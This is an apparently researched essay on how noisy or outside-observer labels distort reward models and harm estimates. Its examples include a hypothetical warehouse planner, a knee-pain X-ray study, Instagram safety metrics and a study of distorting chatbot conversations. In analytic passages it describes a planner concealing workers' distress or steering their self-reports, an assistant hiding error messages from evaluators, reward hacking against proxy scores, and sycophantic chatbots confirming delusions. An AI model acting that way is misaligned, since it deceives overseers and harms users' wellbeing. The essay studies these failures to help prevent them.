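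*Estimating a Logistic Discrimination Functions* describes the same effect in logistic regression, where mislabelled training cases generally pull the weights towards zero. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* reports it in trials that use patients' own accounts to classify them as responders or non-responders to a treatment. Reward models can have the same problem because a linear reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Noise in numerical ratings that would have left the weights unbiased can therefore shrink them if developers convert the ratings into comparisons.

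If noise shrinks every gap by the same factor, the trade-offs stay the same. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates this noise by dividing every gap by a constant. Doubling the constant halves every gap, so simulated raters who had labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time now do so 75% of the time. The planner's weights on P and E would both halve, and its choices would not change. For this reason, *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) judges its estimates by the ratios between weights, not their absolute size.

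Random answers shrink large gaps between learned weights proportionally more than small ones. If raters flip a coin for 30% of answers, a gap of 1 becomes about 0.7 and a gap of 4 becomes about 1.6. The order stays the same, but terrible harms end up too close to moderate ones.

The relative weights change more if raters are unsure only about emotional harm. Suppose attentive raters would pick the worse of two cases 88% of the time when the cases differ by 5 points, whether the difference is physical or emotional. That is a log-odds gap of 2.0, or 0.4 per point. If raters guess at random in 30% of the emotional comparisons and none of the physical ones, the weight of emotional injury drops to about 0.24 per point, or 0.6 of the weight of physical injury. The planner would then choose an action with E = 6 over one with P = 4, even though no rater tended to underrate emotional harm. Comparing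 a physical harm directly with an emotional one is safer here, because random guesses move the vote towards a tie but don't reverse the majority.

Liu and colleagues note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same rater may be much more reliable on some kinds of question than on others, so a single reliability score for each rater can't correct for these differences. Later stages of training may make the problem worse. Some algorithms rescale rewards within groups of answers, and *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that this favours clear-cut preferences over noisier ones that may matter just as much.

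### How much noise reward models tolerate

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public set of comparisons between chatbot answers after randomly swapping some of the labels. Swapping 15% of labels has the same average effect as replacing 30% with coin flips. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved at 16% swapped labels for the smaller model and at 33% for the larger one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 2 should halve at about 20%, roughly in line with these results.

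Developers could easily miss this. When 10% of the labels were swapped, the model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap, so it is a poor check for a planner that multiplies severity by probability.

Wu also found that the effect of label errors depends heavily on which labels are wrong. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. If observers find cases of exclusion hard to tell apart, their mistakes will fall mostly on the close pairs, where wrong labels do the most damage.

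*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) likewise found that accuracy stayed close to normal when 25% of the labels were randomly corrupted. Scores on safety questions fell less than scores on reasoning and difficult chat, perhaps because people's preferences about safety are clearer. If so, label noise should also affect what a model learns about broken bones less than what it learns about loneliness.

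More data can help if the noise has the form the model assumes. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), results followed the same trend as with clean labels even though noise changed 33.6% of the 300,000 simulated labels. However, the theory predicts that the trend appears only with more comparisons when labels are noisy.

Filtering out bad labels is less reliable when the errors cluster around particular features. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on comparisons in which 10% to 40% of the answers were wrong. A leading filter designed for evenly spread errors did much worse with some kinds of clustered error, and in most settings a method with no filter did better. Filtering out surprising answers could be especially damaging when the labels concern psychological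 harm, because if most observers overlook exclusion, the filter would remove the answers of the few who noticed it.

### How weight moves onto visible cues

So far the model has had the correct value of E for every case. Real case descriptions instead contain signs of E, such as crying or an explicit complaint, and people differ in how many signs they give.

Suppose half of the workers are expressive and show 80% of their emotional injury, and the other half are reserved and show 20%. The amount a worker shows is V. Observers add 0.8 to their rating for each point of V, so their ratings still average P + 0.4E across all workers. If the case descriptions record V, the regression gives V a weight of 0.8 and E a weight of zero, even if the developer supplies a perfect measure of E, because the observers' ratings depend on E only through V.

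Action B would cause an emotional injury of 7 to either an expressive worker or a reserved one. If the worker is expressive, the planner can expect V to be 5.6 and the score to be about 4.5, so it rightly chooses action A, which scores 4. If the worker is reserved, V would be 1.4 and the score about 1.1, so the planner chooses B.

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) analyses an extreme version of this in models that grade steps of reasoning. If annotators approve nearly all steps that have some surface feature and almost none that lack it, the model learns to detect the feature rather than valid reasoning.

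Labels from the people harmed would reduce this problem but not remove it. Suppose the labels are exactly right, but the model has only two rough signs of E: a written description and the amount of crying. If the random variation in each sign is as large as the real variation in E, least squares gives each a weight of 0.33. If the description is vaguer, with four times as much random variation, its weight falls to 0.11 and the weight on crying rises to 0.44.

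A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had a similar result for chatbot answers. The length of an answer had no effect on its true value, but better answers tended to be longer, and the model had only a noisy measure of their content. Regression gave length a weight of about 0.53. Noisy labels can also push a model towards such cues. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half of the labels were swapped, which left no information about quality in the labels. A harm model trained on careless labels might learn to score long complaints above short ones.

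Crying is evidence of distress, so a model that uses it may be more accurate on average, but it is more likely to miss distress in people who express it in other ways.

Research on rape complaints suggests that raters may underrate harm to people who control their emotions. The University of Queensland (2019) describes a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 3,128 participants, including criminal justice professionals and mock jurors. Participants found complainants who showed distress more credible than those who controlled their emotions, although many complainants do not become distressed when giving evidence. Credibility is different from severity, but a rater who doubts that something happened will probably not rate it as severe.

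Autistic people may be disadvantaged in the same way. *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility* notes that observers use emotional expression to judge credibility. *Describing the communication of autistic people during experiences of distress*, a scoping review, found studies in which autistic people who were in pain spoke less and had trouble putting the pain into words. If someone complains less as she feels worse, a positive weight on spoken complaints lowers her predicted harm when it should raise it. Observers' expectations can add to the error. According to *Pain Sensitivity and Observer Perception of Pain*, the widespread belief that autistic children are less sensitive to pain may affect how observers interpret their reactions.

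*A child in pain* explains that children generally learn to suppress signs of pain unless the pain is serious, and that people who lack expressive skills are less successful at getting care. It adds that looking vulnerable in front of enemies is risky. The excluded worker is surrounded by the people who exclude her, so she has good reason to hide her distress.

### What optimisation adds

A planner that searches through thousands of plans will make these errors more often than one that chooses between two, because it picks the plan with the lowest score, and underrating a plan's harm lowers its score. Suppose it finds many plans with a true severity of 6, split in different ways between physical and emotional injury. A model trained on observers' labels scores each plan 6 − 0.6E, where E is the severity of the emotional injury, so the planner picks the one in which all the harm is emotional.

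Small trade-offs also add up. If ten safety rules each remove 1 point of physical injury and add 2 points of emotional injury, for example by keeping workers apart, the planner adopts all ten. The total harm it predicts falls by 2, but the true total rises by 10.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that when an objective omits some things people care about, optimising it drives those things to their minimum, provided the optimisation settles on an outcome. In the warehouse, a model with no weight on emotional harm would sacrifice any amount of wellbeing for a little more physical safety. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which even an objective that includes everything people care about can still favour a catastrophic outcome.

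Wu tested the effect of selection by generating 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and using reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained with half of its labels swapped chose answers that were no better than random ones, as judged by a reward model trained on the original labels. The corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

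Developers can limit the damage by keeping the trained system close to an earlier version, averaging several reward models, or subtracting a penalty when the reward is uncertain. These methods, which Liu and colleagues describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work best against errors that differ from model to model. Ten models trained on the same observers' ratings would all learn a weight of 0.4 on emotional harm, so they would agree closely and averaging them would not reduce the error.

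### Hidden distress and favourable reports

The errors described so far were in the labels before the planner acted. A planner that learns from new labels, or scores its results by visible cues, can also raise its scores by changing what people see or report.

With observers' labels, a worker with distress E = 7 and a visibility of 0.4 scores 2.8. Relieving one point of her distress lowers the score to 2.4. Cutting visibility to 0.3 lowers it further, to 2.1, without helping her. Even if the concealment raises her distress to 8, the score is 2.4, the same as if she had been relieved of a point of distress. To reduce visibility, the planner might seat her where nobody passes, or send complaints to a form that few people read. It could choose such plans without any intention to deceive, because they score well.

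*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formally analyzes this problem for evaluators who see only part of what a system does. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the evaluator assumes that no message means no error, training rewards the assistant for hiding failed installations. An evaluator who suspected hidden errors would not reward this. Similarly, the planner gains by suppressing complaints only if observers take silence to mean that workers are content.

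Lang and colleagues prove that when this kind of training leads to worse behaviour than the best available, and events fully determine what evaluators see, the system will make evaluators overestimate its results more than they otherwise would, sacrifice something of real value to make a better impression, or both. In a warehouse, such a sacrifice could mean spending the money for more staff on a wellbeing day with plenty of smiling photographs.

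A planner trained on a worker's self-reports can improve its score by getting her to report less distress. If a message about how much worse other warehouses are leads her to rate her loneliness 5 instead of 7, the score improves as much as it would if her loneliness had actually fallen by 2 points. The planner could also ask right after a pleasant hour, when she is likely to remember the week most favorably. Hiding her distress from bystanders would do little for the score, because she provides the rating and knows how she feels.

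*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines an objective as creating an incentive to influence people if every way of maximising it makes their preferences develop differently than they would without the system. The definition reasonably covers good influence as well as bad, since a counsellor who helps the worker see her situation differently may really relieve her distress. It's impossible to tell from her report alone whether she feels better or has been talked into a lower number. The planner could even lower future reports by leaving people in bad conditions until they get used to them, like the woman who rated ten years of abuse at 2 out of 10.

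A developer is more likely to catch either problem by using the kind of label the planner was not trained on. A worker whose complaints nobody reads can still report how she feels, and raters may notice that a worker who has learned to write 5 is losing sleep and missing shifts.

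## Prediction models trained on one kind of label and tested on the other

In the invented warehouse, changing who labelled the cases changed which plan the planner chose. Researchers have tried something similar with real data by training a model on one source's labels and checking its predictions against the other's. Observers' labels sometimes miss something that is present in the X-ray, recording or text. A model trained on better labels could learn to find it, but new labels won't help if the information isn't in the input.

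### Knee pain that radiologists' grades miss

The clearest experiment concerns physical pain. Black patients in the US report more knee pain than other patients, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same arthritis grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might worsen the pain, or the grade might miss something inside the knee. Doctors developed the usual grade, which runs from 0 to 4, decades ago in white British populations.

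In 2021, researchers published a test of these explanations. They trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients, using each patient's own pain score for the knee as the main label. They also trained it to predict the radiologists' readings, which helped steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients, among whom Black patients reported 10.6 points more pain on a 100-point scale. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap by 9%, to 9.7 points, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it by 43%, to 6.1 points.

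This gives some independent support to the patients' reports. If Black patients had simply rated the same pain higher, nothing about their knees should have explained the gap.

The team also retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on the same number of X-rays from a mixed group. The score from the network without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, and the scores from the mixed networks accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. If the grade accounts for 9% of the gap, these scores account for about 21% and 44%. Patients' own labels helped even when none came from Black patients, but most of the improvement depended on including them. Similarly, a developer who collects self-reports of exclusion only from office staff may still miss some of the ways exclusion affects warehouse night-shift workers.

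The choice of label could affect treatment. The team simulated a rule that offers surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe arthritis. Under the radiologists' grade, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified, compared with 22% under the network's score. Both measures classed the same total number of knees as severely arthritic, but not all the same knees. The team had no data on how patients fared after decisions based on the score, so it is unknown whether the extra patients would benefit from surgery.

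The network still predicted individual patients' pain poorly, explaining 16% of the variation in pain scores, compared with 10% for the grade. Such a weak predictor can account for much of a gap between groups because individual errors largely cancel out in a group's average. But an insurer could not reasonably use it to decide whether a particular patient was exaggerating.

When the team trained the same type of network to predict the radiologists' grades instead, it explained 87% of their variation. A developer who chose the label that was easiest to predict would have chosen the grades. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026), a review of 33 studies, describes a similar problem. It compares models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, where 0.5 is guessing.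 Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, at 0.87, compared with 0.79 for worsening symptoms. But access to care also affects who has surgery, so those models don't predict disease alone.

### Shortcuts and gaps in the knee study

A network can also predict pain for the wrong reasons. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. According to Medical Independent (2025), the networks had the same basic design as in the pain study and reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The X-rays also came from the same source, a large US project called the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Dartmouth Health, the researchers' institution. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* that networks could reliably recognise which clinical centre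 had taken an X-ray. If patients at one centre report more pain, a network could predict pain partly by recognising the centre's equipment.

To check for this, the pain team trained the network on four of the five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating the process for every site. On average, its score accounted for 31% of the racial gap, against 7% for the grade. A quirk of one site can't explain that, because the training data never included X-rays from the test site. The score also still predicted pain after adjustment for race, income and education, so the network wasn't simply identifying Black patients' knees and predicting more pain for them. These checks are fairly convincing, although they can't exclude every shortcut.

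It is less clear whether the network found anything radiologists couldn't see. The team adjusted for 19 features that radiologists had scored, such as bony growths, and the network's score predicted pain as strongly as before. But radiologists had scored most of these features only in patients who met the standard definition of arthritis at some point in the study. For everyone else, the team assumed that the features were absent. In knees that looked healthy by the usual grade, the network may have detected features that radiologists would have recorded if they had been asked to. If so, developers could use a more complete scoring form, which would cost less than a new set of labels.

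A fair-minded radiologist using an incomplete scale would produce the same gap, so explaining the result does not require evidence of prejudice, which is disputed. *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) linked biased judgements of pain to false beliefs about biological differences, but the one recorded replication, from 2024, failed.

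More than half of the racial gap remained after adjusting for the network's score. A report on the study, summarised by UNC School of Medicine, argued that reducing the gap would also require attention to psychological and social causes, including stress from racism, which a better reading of the knee can't measure.

No published study seems to have replicated the racial result in a separate group of patients. Schiratti, Dubois and colleagues (2021) predicted patients' pain grades with an AUC of 0.72 in *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, but they used data from the same project. In the 2026 review, 97% of the studies also used that project's data, and only 27% tested their models on outside data.

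### Speech models and speakers' own ratings

*What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested how well models trained on observers' labels predicted speakers' ratings of their own emotions. The training data came from a collection of 151,654 podcast segments that outside listeners had rated for activation, which runs from calm to excited, and valence, which runs from negative to positive. Some models learned from the sound and others from the transcript.

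The tests used two other collections, MuSE and IEMOCAP. In MuSE, people spoke for about two minutes without a script and rated their feelings straight afterwards. In IEMOCAP, actors performed conversations and rated themselves later while watching the recordings.

El-Tawil and colleagues measured agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2 × covariance / (variance of labels + variance of predictions + (difference between their means)²)

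The concordance correlation reaches 1 only if two sets of numbers are equal, whereas an ordinary correlation shows only whether they rise and fall together. Suppose three workers rate their distress at 2, 4 and 6, and a model predicts 1, 2 and 3. The ordinary correlation is a perfect 1. The covariance is 1.33, the variances are 2.67 and 0.67, and the means differ by 2, so the concordance correlation is (2 × 1.33)/(2.67 + 0.67 + 2²), or 0.36. A low value may mean that the predictions don't rise and fall with the workers' ratings, or that they do but differ from them in average or spread.

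The table shows results for models trained only on the podcasts. The valence row for MuSE comes from a model that uses transcripts, and the other rows come from a model that uses sound. The last column shows how well human observers of the same recordings agreed with the speakers.

| Recordings | Rating | Model against observers | Model against speakers | Observers against speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
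| MuSE, unscripted | Activation | 0.48 | 0.03 | −0.18 |
| MuSE, unscripted | Valence | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| IEMOCAP, acted | Activation | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| IEMOCAP, acted | Valence | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

In the unscripted recordings, the model agreed with speakers about valence roughly as well as human observers did, but neither the model nor the observers agreed with speakers about activation at all. A developer who tested the sound model only against observers would have seen a respectable 0.48 and missed this disagreement with speakers. Some of the drop may have occurred because observers rated short segments while speakers rated a whole monologue.

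The experiment can't rule out that a person's voice reveals how agitated they feel, because nobody trained a model on the MuSE speakers' own ratings, which existed only for whole monologues. El-Tawil and colleagues did train the podcast models further on 2,411 self-rated segments from IEMOCAP. Agreement with the MuSE speakers about activation rose to 0.13 at best, while the sound model's agreement about valence fell from 0.26 to 0.04. This was a weak test of whether first-person labels help, because IEMOCAP's conversations are acted and so are poor preparation for unscripted speech.

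### Why some self-reports were easier to predict

Valence was much easier to predict when people talked about something that mattered to them. A language model, gpt-oss-20B, rated how personally significant each sample was to the speaker, from 1 to 5. When the same model predicted valence, its agreement with the speakers was 0.8 for the most significant MuSE monologues and 0.49 for the next level down, compared with 0.7 and 0.65 for the acted conversations. At the lowest two levels, agreement was near zero for MuSE and about 0.25 for the acted conversations.

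This is encouraging for harm labels, because serious mistreatment matters to the person who describes it. But the language model guessed what was significant from the text, without ratings from the speakers, and the researchers manually checked only a random 10% of its scores for obvious errors. The model may have given high scores to monologues that stated the speaker's situation plainly, which would also make the speaker's feelings easy to predict. An excluded worker who mentions in passing that she ate lunch at her desk would probably get a low score, however much it mattered to her.

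A model may also agree much better with speakers about significant monologues because the feelings in them vary more. Significant monologues might include both weddings and funerals, for example, while trivial ones are all mildly pleasant. El-Tawil and colleagues report almost no correlation between significance and valence in MuSE, but very good and very bad events would cancel out in such a correlation, so the feelings could still vary more in significant monologues. With only 273 monologues in the dataset, the figure for the top level of significance may also rest on few cases.

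Observers agreed much more closely with the actors who had watched their own recordings than with the speakers who rated themselves immediately. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of the ratings is a likely reason. People who watch themselves on video see and hear what an outsider does, and may rate the performance instead of the feeling they had. Acting probably contributed too, because actors try to make emotions visible. If a developer has workers review footage of their shift before rating it, the workers may agree with observers only because the footage led them to rate themselves as an observer would.

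### Diagnoses and bullying on social media

Researchers who predict mental illness from social media have often used stand-ins for a diagnosis, such as a user's public statement that they have a condition. In 2019, Sindhu Ernala and colleagues compared several stand-ins for a schizophrenia diagnosis with clinical diagnoses. Models trained on the stand-ins did well on more data of the same kind but poorly on clinically diagnosed patients. However, the people differed as well as the labels, and people who announce a diagnosis may write differently from most patients.

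In *You Don't Know How I Feel* (2021), Kim, Razi and colleagues kept the posts the same and changed only who labelled them. The posts came from TalkLife, a peer-support app where users choose a category for each post they write. None of the 2,000 posts contained the word "bully", and users had filed 1,200 of them under bullying. Five students read the same posts and classed 535 as bullying. The researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new posts, half of which users had filed under bullying.

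The best model trained on authors' labels found 72% of the bullying posts, while the best one trained on students' labels found 29%. When the student-trained model flagged a post, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the author-trained model. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 62% for the author-trained model and 60% for the student-trained one, where chance would give 50%. So training on authors' labels mainly made the model flag more posts as bullying. A developer might get part of that effect by lowering the student-trained model's threshold for flagging a post.

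The models also relied on somewhat different words. Words about anger had a weight of 0.56 in the student-trained model and 0.32 in the author-trained one, which fits the earlier concern that outside labels shift weight onto visible emotion. Only the author-trained model caught an indignant post saying that a short skirt is no invitation to touch someone. The student-trained model may have missed it because the post described no incident.

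Kim and colleagues take the post's category as a sign that its author had been through something similar, but the author may only have thought that the bullying section was the best place for an opinion. The category is a rough substitute for asking people whether they were bullied, and testing only against authors' categories favours the model trained on those categories.

Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024) criticise this substitute in *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*. They asked 100 Instagram users aged 13 to 21 to share their private messages and flag any that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Research assistants also flagged messages, using the same definition. Among images, audio and videos, the young people flagged 41 messages and the assistants flagged 645, but only 12 messages were on both lists.

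On TalkLife, the outsiders were less likely to see bullying than the people who wrote the posts, but on Instagram they flagged nearly 16 times as many messages as the young people did. Many of the extra messages were sexual jokes between friends. The young people were more likely to flag harassment aimed at them and approaches from strangers. The young people may have missed some real dangers, and they didn't flag their own drinking or drug use. But if the label is supposed to record felt distress, the outsiders on Instagram raised hundreds of false alarms and missed 29 of the 41 messages that had upset someone. Telling them to be stricter would remove some false alarms but wouldn't recover any of those 29 messages.

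Park and colleagues compared labels but did not train a model on them, so it is unknown whether a model could have found the 29 messages. The text of an insult that depends on an old quarrel may look harmless, no matter who labels it.

### When the input doesn't contain the feeling

A developer can test for this before buying a large set of labels. Suppose 1,000 workers share their work messages and rate their own loneliness. The developer trains one model on outside readers' ratings and another on the workers' ratings, then tests both on the self-ratings of workers not used in training. If the second model explains 30% of the variation and the first explains 10%, the messages contained information that the readers' ratings left out. If both explain 10%, the developer can double the number of workers and try again. If the second model still doesn't improve, the messages probably lack the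 information, and the developer needs another input, such as how often colleagues reply to each worker.

First-person labels can still be useful for the warehouse planner when the input doesn't show who is suffering. Suppose two workers both write that they had coffee alone. One rates her loneliness at 2 and the other at 8, while outside readers give both a 2. A model trained on the readers' labels will predict 2 for both. A model trained on the workers' own labels will predict 5 for both, which is the correct average but wrong for both women. The planner would then give solitary breaks the correct weight when it compares shift plans, but it would have to ask the women which of them needed help.

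## Chatbots and social platforms steered by user reports or outside ratings

In 2021, Meta had two measures of how often people had bad experiences on Instagram, and their results differed greatly. One relied on outside ratings from reviewers, who checked content against the company's rules. Meta used these ratings to estimate "prevalence", the share of views that went to rule-breaking posts. The other was an internal survey that asked users what had happened to them in the past seven days.

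Bejar described the survey to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). He led Facebook's engineering work on user safety until 2015 and consulted for Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021. Among users aged 13 to 15, as many as 21.8% said they had been the target of bullying in the past week, and 39.4% said they had compared themselves unfavourably with others. The first estimate for unwanted sexual advances was 24.4%, but the research team later revised it to 13%.

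Bejar told Meta's leaders that the company's public figures grossly understated these harms. He also argued that Meta's choice of metrics determined what it worked on, because those metrics affect how many staff a department gets and what they have an incentive to improve.

### Why the two counts differed

IBTimes UK's *Meta Under Fire* reports Bejar's claim that some bad experiences were up to 100 times as common as Meta's public figures indicated. Part of a gap like that comes from what each measure counts. Suppose one content view in 2,000 goes to a post that breaks the bullying rules, and each teenager views 500 posts a week. If the bad posts are spread evenly, the share of teenagers who see at least one is

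1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ = 22%

Even if reviewers and teenagers agreed about every post, prevalence would be 0.05% and the weekly survey figure 22%, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much harm the reviewers missed. The real survey asked teenagers whether they were the target of bullying, which is different from seeing it.

Bejar's earlier work at Facebook is better evidence, because users and staff were judging the same content. Before 2015, well over 90% of the issues people reported did not technically break company policy. In half the cases teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked benign to staff. For example, a photo of a party may hurt a girl who wasn't invited but look harmless to everyone else.

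In Facebook's research on reported posts, 90% of the people who had shared them described their intentions as positive or neutral, 6% knew the post might upset someone, and 4% wanted to provoke. Many of these posts would rightly be rated low for wrongfulness but high for felt distress. Bejar gave these figures from internal research without sample sizes or methods, and people who report posts are not typical users. Still, unless the figures are very wrong, a count of rule-breaking posts is a poor measure of distress.

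Counting complaints would have missed most bad experiences. Bejar told Meta's leaders that 51% of Instagram users had a bad experience in a given week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of the reports got the content removed. Out of a million users, that is 510,000 with a bad experience, 5,100 reports and 102 removals. A model trained on removals would learn from one bad experience in 5,000.

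The design of the reporting form seems to be partly responsible for the low reporting rate. Bejar says platforms often make people misdescribe their experience to fit categories taken from the rules. His team at Facebook had instead asked teenagers what was happening, what emotion they felt and how intense it was, in words developed with teenagers, and used the answers to offer help. At first, 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds who started the questions finished them. In a later version, which had more steps and covered more problems, 82% did. The wording may not explain the whole increase, because the problems covered also changed. Offering options such as saying that someone was being annoying also reduced the number of posts staff had to review.

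### Meta's reply and the courts

Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said in a 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic", according to The Straits Times' *Nearly 1 in 5 young teens on Instagram*. The article covers another result from the 2021 survey, in which nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see. A Meta spokesman stressed that the figure came from asking users, not from reviewing posts.

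Mosseri has a point, since the revision from 24.4% to 13% is large and Bejar's testimony doesn't explain it. Teenagers may also misremember which week something happened, or disagree about what counts as an unwanted advance. But Mosseri also said that most of the explicit images arrived in private messages, and that Meta has to consider users' privacy when it reviews those. For this kind of harm, reviewers often can't see the content. Even the revised figure means that about one in eight young teenagers received an unwanted sexual advance in a single week.

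Courts have since ruled against Meta, but they did not decide which measure was more accurate. According to WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026), a New Mexico jury considered in March 2026 whether specific statements executives made about safety had misled users. The jury found 75,000 violations of consumer protection law, which led to a $375 million penalty. In August, a judge ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis in the state and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. The evidence included an estimate that one in ten of the state's 11- to 17-year-olds had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media, according to The Indian Express' *Why a US court ordered Meta to pay nearly $1 billion*. *Meta ordered to pay $567 million in New Mexico* (Hay, Knauth and Novak Jones,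 2026) reports that Meta will appeal.

These rulings support Bejar's complaint that Meta overstated its platforms' safety to the public. They don't validate the survey, since a company can mislead people about safety whichever measure is better. They also won't bring about Bejar's proposal that Instagram's recommendations learn from what teenagers say upsets them. According to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026), the judge said he could not order changes to the algorithm because of free speech and a federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts.

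A federal trial brought by 29 states began the same month, and Bejar testified on the first day. Meta soon settled with almost every state attorney general. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Getting to yes on safe social media for teens*, describes the settlement as a fast way to get safety rules that lawmakers had wanted but could not impose.

### What a thumbs-up measures

Chatbot developers also get feedback directly from users, usually through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. A thumbs-up is a first-person signal that someone liked an answer, not a report of harm, and users usually give it before they have done anything with the answer.

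Suppose the excluded warehouse worker asks a chatbot whether her colleagues despise her. It tells her they clearly do and drafts an angry message to the team. She feels understood and presses thumbs-up. The next day she sends the message, and by the end of the week nobody will sit near her. Her approval was sincere, but nobody asked how lonely she was before or after the conversation. She also couldn't compare the answer with a more helpful one.

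In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for distortion. For instance, a conversation in which Claude confirms a delusion counts as having severe potential for distorting beliefs, whether or not the user comes to believe the delusion more firmly.

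A small language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make distortion more likely, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot.

To check Opus's ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus chose the same level as the person for 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level for 96%. Coming within one level is a lenient test, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would pass it for every label except "severe". The filter dropped about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

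Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs several of the researchers, states the rates more plainly. The table lists them beside the approval results, which come from a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations.

| What the conversation could distort | Conversations with severe potential | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when distortion seemed to have happened |
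|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

The rates are rough. If Opus wrongly marked one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severely distorting beliefs, those mistakes would account for most of the first figure, and a check of 50 conversations is too small to reliably detect an error that rare. The differences between topics are larger and probably more trustworthy. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software.

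Users' higher approval of these conversations is the more important result for anyone who trains a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Anthropic notes that people who rate answers may not be typical users and probably rate more often when an answer is unusually good or bad. The comparison also doesn't show that people liked the distorting part of a conversation, because the same people didn't rate a more careful answer. But if they had noticed the distortion and minded it, the approval rate should have been lower.

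Experimental evidence suggests that people like being agreed with. In a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship but rated its answers higher in quality.

### Approval after something went wrong

The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it seems that users changed their minds once they had been harmed. The classifier identified distorted actions partly by looking for regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" after sending a message drafted by Claude. Users who express regret will tend to press thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues also did not follow anyone over time, so the column compares different conversations rather than earlier and later ratings from the same person. For value judgements, they could not find a clear example on which to check the classifier.

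The result in the first row is harder to dismiss. People who seemed to have adopted a false belief gave higher ratings than average, even though some of them appeared to have ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. Someone who thinks a chatbot has exposed a conspiracy against them is probably grateful to the chatbot.

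Many harmed users will also never appear in this column. If a person sends a message the chatbot drafted, loses a friend over it and never reopens the conversation, the only feedback on record is her original thumbs-up.

### Whether a reward model corrects for this

Chatbots don't usually learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone, so Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model pick the best from larger and larger samples. The share of distorting answers among its picks should have risen with sample size if the reward model favoured distortion, and fallen if it penalised distortion.

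The share hardly changed. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings suggest that they prefer such answers. The reward model had not learned that preference, but it did not select against these answers either. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the answers was noisy, sometimes giving different grades to similar-looking answers. Still, the 32 answers to a prompt usually included some that left the decision to the user, and a reward model that favored those would have picked them more often.

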